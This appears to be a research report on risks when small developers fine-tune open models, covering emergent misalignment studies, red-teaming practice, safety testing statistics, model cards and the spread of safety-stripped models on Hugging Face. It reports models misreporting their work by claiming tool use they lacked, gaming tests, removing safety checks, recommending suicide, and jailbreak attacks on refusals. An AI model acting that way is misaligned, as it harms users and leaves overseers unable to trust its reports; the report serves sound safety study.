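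Changing the form of the data while keeping its content, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. The internal change also differed between datasets. In one model trained on bad medical advice, 4.48% of answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own "misalignment direction" from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If both datasets had activated the same evil character, removing the second direction should also have lowered the rate.

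Li and colleagues' comparison with models told to act evil is less convincing, because it relies on an average and the models differed widely. On average, the harmfulness of the answers from models told to act evil had almost no relation to distance. The researchers take this as a sign that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from acting evil on instruction. But for Olmo-3.1-32B, the correlation was nearly the same when the model was prompted to be evil (−0.66) as after training on insecure code (−0.65).

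Gradients also link the training data to the later misbehaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of secure and insecure code with those of the harmful answers that fine-tuned models gave to unrelated questions. In a Mistral model, when one insecure and one secure example were chosen at random, the insecure one's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The product g · h from the previous section applies here to a different kind of harm.

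These results are strong evidence against the account in which a model has one evil character that is either on or off. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which training strengthens several bad traits and the prompt affects which appear. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different features, and Dubiński and colleagues describe "conditional personas".

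### How often other researchers find it

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences to complete. A judge model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun. The researchers ran the open-model training twice with different random seeds, and called the effect consistent if the two copies' scores differed significantly both times.

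GPT-4o showed the effect again, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it consistently. Three others showed it in one run out of two. Severity rose with model size (r = 0.67), although a few very large models account for most of that correlation.

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found changes in all four model families tested, using models of only 1 to 3 billion parameters. But Syed used a different measure, counting replies to non-programming prompts that contained code or code-like text. Each model gave 4 such replies out of 115 before training and between 43 and 76 afterwards. Unrequested code shows that narrow training has affected unrelated tasks, but it isn't malicious in itself. Dubiński and colleagues exclude answers containing code from several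 of their tests, and Wang and colleagues' grader doesn't class code as misaligned. A small model could therefore easily pass Schreiber and Goldstein's test and fail Syed's.

The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues is harder to square with a size threshold. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the increase that was possible:

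Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 70% therefore scores 0.25. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average, 0.565, compared with 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. Even Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217, and scores showed no clear relation to model size. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero. Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's result, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.001, possibly because its unusual design left LoRA with less of the model to change.

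Most of this disagreement probably comes from the training data. In Domingues and colleagues' own experiments, insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the original eight questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all of them became significantly worse on the alignment test. The models learned some of this behaviour directly from the medical advice, because the test includes questions about human safety. Still, the result of two in 12 applies to insecure code, so it gives little reassurance to a company that trains a small model on medical text.

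Other replications suggest that the effect is fragile. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six small models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice mixed with ordinary chat, only one of which showed significant misalignment (18%). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found misalignment rates well under 1%. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment, but the results varied greatly with seemingly minor properties of the training data. The effect is real but hard to predict for any particular model and dataset.

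### Which tasks and subjects it reaches

Training a model on wrong advice generally causes more misbehaviour than training it on insecure code. Wang and colleagues caused broad misbehaviour by training models on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than absurd ones, and someone checking the data would miss them more easily. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

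In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the subject or the task of the training data has more effect on how misbehaviour spreads. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one combination at a time. Misbehaviour spread more readily to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks within the same subject. It also spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling people what to do.

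For the clinic company, training on flawed medical advice could therefore worsen the assistant's advice about money or travel while leaving its summaries of medical notes mostly unaffected. Open-ended questions are generally riskier because they allow answers that are both coherent and harmful.

### Which data could cause it by accident

None of these studies documents a developer who caused emergent misalignment by accident and then published the model. Researchers made the misaligned models in these studies on purpose. The lack of documented accidents is weak evidence of safety, since few people test published derivatives for emergent misalignment, but it means the risk to a small developer is inferred from laboratory work.

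The case closest to an accident comes from OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues found that their version of GPT-4o without refusal training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Nobody had known about this behaviour. Fine-tuning that model on harmless text written by people raised its overall misalignment to as much as three times its original level. The researchers don't know whether other models would respond the same way. If they do, a developer who starts from a model without refusal training could make it more misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

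Flawed code is the most obvious possible cause, because programmers often write security holes. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software, and on collections of wrong answers that people had written. Misalignment stayed below 1% once they excluded models that had become incoherent. When they mixed secure code with deliberately insecure code written by a model, even mild misalignment appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. A company that trains a model on its own ordinary, imperfect code therefore seems unlikely to cause broad misalignment.

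Subtly wrong health answers were enough to cause mild misalignment when they made up 25% of the training data. A clinic's real conversations are unlikely to contain that much bad advice. But a small developer might generate training conversations with another model, and a faulty instruction or a weak generator could make a large share of them wrong in a consistent way. Reddy and colleagues report that Vetter and colleagues found signs that model-written phrasing matters for the effect, so a model's wrong answers may be riskier training data than human mistakes.

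Training on examples of gaming a score is a subtler case. A developer might collect successful solutions to programming tasks without noticing that some succeeded by altering the tests. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 such solutions. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it more often claimed to have answered questions that needed tools it didn't have, and it was more likely to remove safety checks to make software run faster. A business could encounter faults like these in practice.

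Adding good data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary chat, and the model appeared almost perfectly aligned in standard tests. But when a prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python template, as in the training data, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned, although only a fifth of the data was insecure code. Clean data can strengthen the effect under some conditions. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on score-gaming examples that all carried the same special instruction. The model misbehaved about as often as before, at 7%. After they added clean examples without the instruction, the rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present.

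### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps and found that broad misbehaviour usually appeared after the models had learned the task. By step 8 of 40, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task, and its answers were still not significantly worse than its twin's. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the researchers could have stopped training before the misbehaviour appeared and kept at least 90% of task performance.

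This finding is useful, but it helps a small developer less than it appears to. The model was being trained to write insecure code, so a version saved at step 8 would still do so. The researchers also found the safe step by comparing each model with a matching one trained on secure code. A developer who doesn't know that the data are flawed has no reason to train the second model, and the method provides no other way to tell when to stop.

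Early stopping also failed with reckless medical advice, the case where the clinic company would need it most. Misalignment appeared at about 39% of progress, compared with 93% for code, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of task performance. Even with code, stopping early may only hide the problem. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes the effect in that model as suppressed, not removed.

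### What a refusal test would miss

A test that only counts refusals would probably not detect emergent misalignment. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, refusals fell most in Ministral-3-14B, which also had by far the largest rise in misbehaviour, but the average fall was only 6.3 percentage points. Gemma-3-12B refused slightly more often after training, yet its misbehaviour score was 0.220. A test that grades how harmful the replies are would detect more, since dangerous content was among the behaviours that increased, but it would still miss a model that deceives people who ask innocent questions.

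The original eight questions are a better check, and scores on them correlate strongly with scores on the broader benchmark (0.84). But they can miss specific faults. Training on one dataset of wrong maths answers produced a score of zero on the eight questions but raised deception by 0.31 on the benchmark's scale. The questions can also miss behaviour that depends on the prompt's format, so the clinic company would need to put innocent questions into the exact template its product uses and compare the answers with the original instruct model's.

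It would need a lot of answers, too. If a fraction p of answers is misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.4% of a model's answers are bad, a developer who reads 100 answers has a 33% chance of seeing a bad one, and would need to read about 750 for a 95% chance. An assistant that handles 1,000 messages a day would give about four bad answers daily.

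## Why small developers test less, and what they miss

Reading 750 answers to innocent questions would check the clinic company's assistant for only one kind of fault. Large developers test for many more kinds before they release a model, and a five-person company could not repeat all of that work. But some of it is fairly cheap, so a lack of money only partly explains why small developers test less.

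### What comprehensive red-teaming includes

Comprehensive red-teaming has six parts. The developer runs automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, and usually has another model grade the replies. Experts attack the model by hand to find weaknesses that the benchmarks don't cover. In dangerous-capability tests, specialists measure how much the model could help with something such as a biological weapon if it didn't refuse. Testers also hold long conversations with the model and let it use tools such as a web browser, because a model that gives one safe reply may become unsafe later in the conversation or when it can act on a computer. Outside evaluators repeat some of the work, partly because developers have reasons to overlook faults in their own models. The developer also retests the model after each change.

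OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all six for a closed model released in September. In the automated jailbreak tests, attacker models wrote prompts designed to get round Astra's refusals. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so Astra couldn't pass just by recognising familiar attacks. In longer conversations, the attacker adapted to Astra's answers, and OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This standard is demanding because a model that fails one attempt in fifty has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 15 independent attempts.

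To test dangerous capabilities, biologists with doctorates wrote 156 questions about laboratory procedures that aren't available online, and 12 independent experts answered them for comparison. OpenAI's security staff supervised Astra while it spent 29 hours finding a way to break into a web browser and another 12 hours adapting the attack to the official release. The nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biological capabilities, the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, and four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing and found no material regressions.

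Computing time is the clearest indication of what testing costs. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming took the equivalent of 200,000 hours (about 23 years) on a single A100, a common data-centre chip. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, not counting the computing for the attacker models. OpenAI warns that even a test without failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings.

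Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows why a developer should retest even a modest upgrade. In long conversations, the new model handled questions about biological weapons more safely than its predecessor, Opus 5, but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. In single replies, it was slightly less safe, mainly on illegal substances. Averaging the results across subjects could have hidden these changes.

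### Why a small developer does less

Small developers are usually said to test less because testing is expensive, experts are scarce, and neither the law nor customers require it. They are also said to judge success by task accuracy and to assume that the original model's tests still apply. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

Cost rules out much of what OpenAI did, but automated benchmarks are cheap. For *Safety Direction Adapter*, two researchers assembled 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. If the clinic company's 8-billion-parameter model answered each prompt with 500 tokens, it would generate about 6.3 million tokens. At two operations per weight per token, this would take about 10¹⁷ operations, or four minutes on the chip the company used for training. Chips generate text much less efficiently than they train models, but even at a tenth of the speed the run would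 take under an hour. Grading the replies would add to the cost, but the company could probably still afford the test.

Interpreting the results is harder. Han and Takahashi had three AI judges label each reply, and in one set of about 276,000 replies the judges agreed unanimously on only 22.4%. Three judges answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would agree 25% of the time, though some tests seem to have allowed more than two labels, which would make chance agreement somewhat rarer. The choice of judge could even reverse a finding. When the researchers measured how much an experimental repair improved the safety of their small Qwen derivatives, the majority vote showed a gain of 3.5 points, while one judge alone showed a loss of 22. A small developer would probably use a single judge and never learn that another disagreed. The weak agreement is also a reason to be cautious about the study's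 average safety losses.

Scores on ready-made medical tests also need careful interpretation. OpenAI adjusts scores on HealthBench, its public test of health advice, because longer answers can earn more points. If the clinic company trained its model to write short messages, the unadjusted score might fall just because the answers are shorter.

Small developers also face little outside pressure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU rules on disclosing safety risks mainly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Californian rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶. The clinic company's fine-tuning took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, about one 20-millionth of the EU threshold, although other laws may apply to a medical product.

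Customers don't seem to make up for this, at least on model hubs. Chae and colleagues studied the model cards (the pages where developers describe their models) of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found no meaningful relation between a model's downloads and the number of governance-related keywords on its card, with downloads accounting for less than 1% of the variation. This suggests downloaders don't reward careful documentation, but it is weak evidence about paying customers. All 500 models were already popular, and a hospital buying an assistant may ask questions that a hobbyist wouldn't.

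The claim about task accuracy has better support. Developers naturally measure whatever they fine-tuned the model to improve. Chae and colleagues note that model cards emphasise performance, while sections on risks are optional and often thin. A developer who checks only accuracy can miss a large fall in refusals, like the one in Seth and colleagues' clinical model.

It is less clear how many developers believe that the original model's tests still apply. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who adapts a model for a school app without realising that the training also removed its safeguards. The example is hypothetical, and the brief doesn't survey developers. The mistake would be easy to make, however. Meta's card for the base version of Llama-3.2-1B describes the company's safety measures, even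 though that version hasn't had instruct training. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), standard evaluations also often fail to flag accidental losses of safeguards, so even a developer who retests may be falsely reassured.

### A census of model cards

Han and Takahashi also roughly count how many developers report any safety work. They drew the small models in their audit from 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using a January 2026 list of models. An AI judge answered four yes-or-no questions about each of the 1,298 model cards that contained certain keywords about fine-tuning or safety. They did the same for derivatives of two larger models. The percentages below are shares of all the derivatives they collected.

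| What the card describes | Four models of 1–2 billion parameters | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All derivatives collected | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Task | 1,067 (39.7%) | 1,878 (56.0%) | 101 (76.5%) |
| Training method | 1,060 (39.4%) | 2,085 (62.2%) | 105 (79.5%) |
| Dataset | 362 (13.5%) | 815 (24.3%) | 57 (43.2%) |
| Safety | 147 (5.5%) | 324 (9.7%) | 12 (9.1%) |

The small models' cards were about seven times as likely to describe the task as to mention safety. This fits the claim that developers care more about accuracy, but part of the explanation is that many of them document very little. Only 13.5% of the small derivatives had cards that described the training data, even though their developers must have known what it was.

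The 5.5% figure is the share of cards in which the judge found any explicit mention of safety-related aims or measures, which needn't include a test. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model and one of the three judges that rarely agreed on replies. The keyword filter may also have discarded some cards that discussed safety in other words. Among the 1,298 cards that passed the filter, the share was 11.3%.

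The count of "yes" cards includes both models with safety measures and models whose makers deliberately tried to remove them. Of the derivatives on Han and Takahashi's shortlist, 11 had a safety note, and the makers of at least four of these had set out to remove the model's refusals. Because the shortlist was hand-picked, it can't show how common this is among all the "yes" cards.

A safety note on a model's card was also a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose card describes content-safety data, scored 14.2 points below its instruct model on safety. Vikhr-Instruct, which has no safety note, scored 6.2 points above the same instruct model.

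A company may test its product thoroughly and never publish the results, especially if it charges for the product but offers the model as a free download. A lack of published results therefore doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The census shows that few developers report safety work, which is consistent with a testing gap but doesn't measure it. The lack of reporting matters most to people who reuse a derivative, because the model card may be the only information they have.

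### What a hundred prompts can show

Suppose that the clinic company does test its assistant with 100 harmful prompts, and that all the replies are safe. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. In general, the upper limit after n clean trials is roughly

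3 / n

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many harmful requests its users send. If five of the 1,000 messages the assistant receives each day were harmful requests (an invented figure), a 3% failure rate would mean about one unsafe reply a week.

The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. If the 100 prompts covered ten topics equally, the company would have only ten clean replies about, say, self-harm. These would be compatible with a failure rate of 26% on that topic.

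Checking for drift means comparing two failure rates, which takes more prompts when the difference is small. If the instruct model fails at a rate p₁ and the derivative at p₂, the number of prompts for each model is about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 2% failure rate from a 4% one, the company would need roughly 1,140 prompts per model. Sending both models the same prompts can reduce that number to about 400 in the best case, where the derivative fails on every prompt that the instruct model fails on.

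Large losses are much easier to detect. Refusals by Seth and colleagues' clinical model fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and the same formula gives about 33 prompts per model to detect a fall of that size. A hundred prompts would probably have caught the worst losses in their experiments, so a small developer has little excuse for skipping such a short test. The test is misleading only if the developer takes a clean result as proof that failures are rare.

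More prompts help only if they resemble how people use the product. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same standing instructions, including an order to refuse harmful requests, and they warn that their results don't estimate how each model behaves in its usual setting. The clinic company would need to test with its own instructions, in every language its patients use, and include long conversations as well as the innocent questions that might reveal emergent misalignment.

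### When size is a poor guide

Some large open-weight developers also seem to test little. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. It may still have run safety tests, but outsiders have little reason to assume that it tested thoroughly.

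Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices varied among Western companies in July 2025. Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, and France's Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing. In Chae and colleagues' sample, the number of safety keywords in a model card depended more on who had made the model than on its popularity. Meta's and Google's cards contained many, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models relatively few.

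If an instruct model refuses nothing in some area, fine-tuning can't lower its refusal rate there, so a drift test will show no loss. The clinic company could then conclude that its model was safe when the original was already unsafe. It therefore needs to check the fine-tuned model's actual failure rate as well as the change from the original.

There is less evidence that small teams often test well. Han and Takahashi's audit shows that two people can run a broad set of automated tests, but they are researchers at a Japanese national institute, and testing was the purpose of their project. A few small developers in their shortlist describe safety measures. The developer of CyberXP_Agent, a cybersecurity model, calls for human oversight in the model's card, and the maker of a Qwen model for using software tools included penalties related to refusals in its training. These examples show that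 small developers can take safety seriously, but they don't show how many test their models.

Comprehensive red-teaming may be too much to require of every developer, because a narrow product may need only narrow tests. If a company fine-tunes a medical assistant on clinic conversations, the training is unlikely to teach the model much about designing viruses, so the company can reasonably rely on the upstream developer's dangerous-capability tests, if there were any. It has more reason to test how the assistant responds to overdoses, urgent symptoms and signs of suicidal intent. It can also restrict what the assistant does by filtering messages and not giving it access to tools.

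This reasoning holds only while the company controls the product. If it publishes the weights, other people can use them without the filters and for purposes it never considered. Even a private assistant needs some tests outside its subject, because refusals can weaken on topics absent from the training data. A sensible minimum for the clinic company would be a broad automated comparison with the instruct model, followed by more detailed tests of the medical situations patients are likely to raise.

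### Sharing the work

Shared test suites are the cheapest remedy. One team can assemble the prompts, grading instructions and software for thousands of developers to use. Much of this material already exists, including Seth and colleagues' SafeTune and the public benchmarks in Han and Takahashi's audit. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A developer could use it to screen a product's replies, and perhaps to help grade tests.

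Henderson and colleagues complain that most companies keep their safety tools private even when they release their models. They want policymakers to encourage sharing, so that downstream developers can restore safeguards after fine-tuning. Upstream developers are well placed to share safety tests because they have already run them on the original model. If they published the prompts and the original model's results, a downstream developer would only need to test the fine-tuned model, provided it used the same settings and judge.

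Public tests lose value over time because developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI thinks exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated Astra's perfect score on one hacking test. In one task, the model failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. A shared suite therefore needs some private prompts and regular replacements, so someone has to pay for its upkeep. It also needs a judge whose labels people have checked, or everyone who uses the suite will get the same grading errors.

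Developers could also pool the cost of expert work. In a hypothetical example, if experts charged $60,000 to write a set of difficult medical conversations, 200 companies could split the fee and pay $300 each. The shared set would miss faults specific to one company's model, but models fine-tuned from the same original probably share many faults.

Hands-on attacks on individual models are much harder to share. One expert spending a working day on each of the 6,041 derivatives in the census of small models and Llama-3.1-8B would need about 27 years. A public body or model hub that subsidised such testing would therefore have to choose which models to examine. A little-known model that answers patients' questions may deserve testing before a popular one that writes stories, so download counts alone may not be enough to decide. None of the research here measures whether subsidised testing would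 work.

Better model cards would make existing testing more useful to others. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that covers a model's origins, the sources of its safety training, and its observed behaviour under realistic misuse. They treat benchmark scores as optional and less important than origins. This order seems wrong for derivative models, because nobody can yet predict from a model's origins and training data how much safety it will lose. The card should put the results of retesting first.

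A useful entry would identify the exact version tested, the instruct model used for comparison, the prompts, the standing instructions and the judge, and give both models' results. It should also let the developer state that nobody has tested the model since it was modified. That takes seconds to fill in, and users can't learn it from a blank card.

Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often cost a lot and inform nobody. They reply that people who read model cards are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This reply is weaker for small developers, some of whom know little about safety testing, so the entry should be short enough for a non-specialist to complete and understand. The researchers also accept that developers may report selectively or choose tests that make a model look safe, and they suggest outside audits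 and checks by model hubs. Safety information can also become separated from a model or go out of date as people modify and republish the model. An accurate card for the clinic company's model would be of little use for judging a version that someone else had merged and compressed.

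## Where fine-tuned models are published, copied and removed

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. If the clinic company published its assistant there, anyone could copy it, compress it, build it into a program or sell access to it without telling the company. If the assistant turned out to give dangerous advice, deleting the original wouldn't stop people from using copies they had already downloaded or found elsewhere.

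### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parent model that each uploader named. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants. Eighteen were direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest compressed versions. Only two of the fine-tunes had children, but the tree still reached five generations. Many trees are broad and shallow, with many models derived directly from one popular model, though some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

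Among 320,065 pairs of a parent model and a model derived from it, the derivative had a different licence about 15% of the time, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include its terms. Derivatives that drop this licence most often take Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. A developer who reads only the derivative's licence could easily miss the original restrictions, whether or not they still legally apply.

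Documentation also gets thinner, with a parent's model card about twice as long as its child's on average. About 30% of derivatives have cards with wording typical of automatically generated text. A short card does little harm if it links to a fuller one, but the parent's card describes a different model, and the software that fills in a card can't determine whether anyone tested the new model.

The trees include only the relationships that uploaders declared. If the uploader of a fine-tuned model leaves the parent field blank, the model appears to have been made from scratch, so the real trees must be larger.

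### How often people download derivatives

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 Hugging Face models between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted each user at most once a day to limit the effect of automated downloads. In the last year of the data, three organisations that repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recently created models. Repackaging usually means compressing a model or converting it to suit a particular program.

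The researchers also labelled a sample of the most popular models by hand. In that sample, quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025, and models fine-tuned with adapters or similar methods reached 8.8%. Some models belong to both groups, so the two shares can't be added. The shares also include image generators, which have many amateur developers.

A compressed copy can be downloaded far more often than the original. On Hugging Face's list of trending models in late October 2026, one group's compressed copy of a new DeepSeek model had 1.38 million downloads, while DeepSeek's own version had 117,000. A compressed copy of another new model, flint, had 178,000 downloads, while the original had 14,000. Both examples come from a list of unusually popular models, so the typical ratio may be much lower. Still, if the clinic company added a warning to its model card, most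 users of a compressed copy might never see it.

### From upload to chat bot

The company would first upload the weights with a card that names the instruct model it started from. Anyone could then download the model and test it. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a security company scans models on the hub for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. The scan might find a virus in the file, but it wouldn't detect that the model had stopped treating an overdose as an emergency. Either the company or Hugging Face could delete the page. Even before that, outsiders would lack part of the model's history, because the company couldn't publish its patients' conversations.

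Another account might then compress the model and upload the smaller version under its own name. The clinic company could delete its own page but not the copy, which only the copier or Hugging Face could remove. The copier might not link back to the company. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs, couldn't identify the base model for 6.3% of the Hugging Face uploads it studied, mostly repackaged copies of models with custom names. If the copier pasted in the company's model card, the test results on it would describe only the uncompressed version.

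Many application developers get their models from Ollama, a program that can download and start a model with one command and has its own registry. Ollama can inspect or remove a copy in that registry, but Hugging Face can't. Once someone downloads the model, it runs on their computer, where neither company can see it. A busy programmer might read nothing about the model's origin except its name in the registry.

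That programmer might build the model into a symptom checker and publish the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. GitHub could take down the code, but the weights would remain in the registry and on users' computers. Inspectors would gain some information from the symptom checker's page, because 10a Labs found that application pages reveal more about how people use a model than the model's own page does. People who installed the symptom checker might never learn which model it used.

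Finally, someone could run the symptom checker on a server and offer it as a website or a chat bot on a messaging service such as Telegram. The operator could filter messages, watch for misuse and shut the service down, as the developer of a closed model can. Telegram could block the bot, though the operator might connect the same model to a new one. Outside testers could send the bot questions but couldn't examine the model's weights. A patient who received a dangerous answer would see only the conversation. To find the cause, an investigator would have to trace the model back through the bot, the application, the registry and the compressed copy to the clinic company, and any of those links could be missing.

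### Safety-stripped models and their copies

Researchers know most about how safety-stripped models spread, because many of their makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face using keywords in several languages and checked everything that 15 prolific makers had published. It then used GPT-5 to classify the 17,727 results, which included 3,471 original safety-stripped models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies.

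Makers and copiers are mostly different people. At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is much more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them made 36% on its own. That account takes public requests for models to compress. There are about 2.4 copies per original on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine per original.

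In November 2025, new software automated much of the work of removing safeguards. Makers published about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend safety-stripped models. The instructions for 43% of them mention Ollama, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. The number of new applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, before the surge in new models and at about the time Ollama's registry matured. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to convenience than to the number of models available. The timing alone can't prove this, but the conclusion also fits the fact that 30% of the applications use one easily installed family of models.

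The study classifies 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, but this figure needs more caution because the category includes any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, as well as hacking, fraud and malware. The study puts all the other applications in an "ambiguous" group and classes none as harmless, even though 16% of them process documents. It found only nine dedicated malware generators. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), an average of about seven each, which suggests that most have few users.

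No person checked a sample of the classifier's decisions, so its error rate is unknown. 10a Labs searched only one hub, which leaves out China's ModelScope and private sharing, and a keyword search will miss makers who don't advertise. The figures also count uploads, and several uploads can contain the same weights. The figure of 3,471 is therefore not a reliable count of the distinct safety-stripped models in the world.

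These uploads make up well under 1% of the models on Hugging Face, but some of them are very popular. The security vendor ThreatDown counted 22 million downloads in 30 days for just over 6,000 models whose publishers had labelled them as lacking safeguards. In late October, a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with its safeguards removed had 1.73 million downloads, against 7.52 million for the original. WYSU (2026), an American radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method of removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one person or program can download it many times, and they don't measure how much harm the models do.

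### What Hugging Face prohibits and removes

Hugging Face's rules let it remove models and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an independent archive of those rules, has a version dated April 2025 that was still on the site in August 2026. Uploaders must take steps to reduce the risk that people will use their models to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The policy also bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as ConductAtlas quotes it, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Users can report a model, and each report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. An uploader who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

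The first of these cyber rules depends on the maker's purpose, because it uses the word "designed". The clinic company designed its model to help patients, so the rule wouldn't apply however badly the model behaved. A general-purpose model with no refusals is harder to judge, because it may write malware on request even if its maker wanted it for fiction. But the rule on malicious code, read literally, could cover almost any capable programming model, including many that Hugging Face clearly intends to allow.

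A removal in early October 2026 shows how unclear the boundary is between models Hugging Face removes and models it allows. Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) reports that the company took down a safety-stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up another safety-stripped version from the same account without those words in its name, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The maker claims this second version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

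Models from other accounts also stayed up even though their descriptions promoted them for cyberattacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware. So the way makers advertise their models does not seem to explain which ones Hugging Face removes. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Its moderators may not have seen them all, since no team could read three million model pages.

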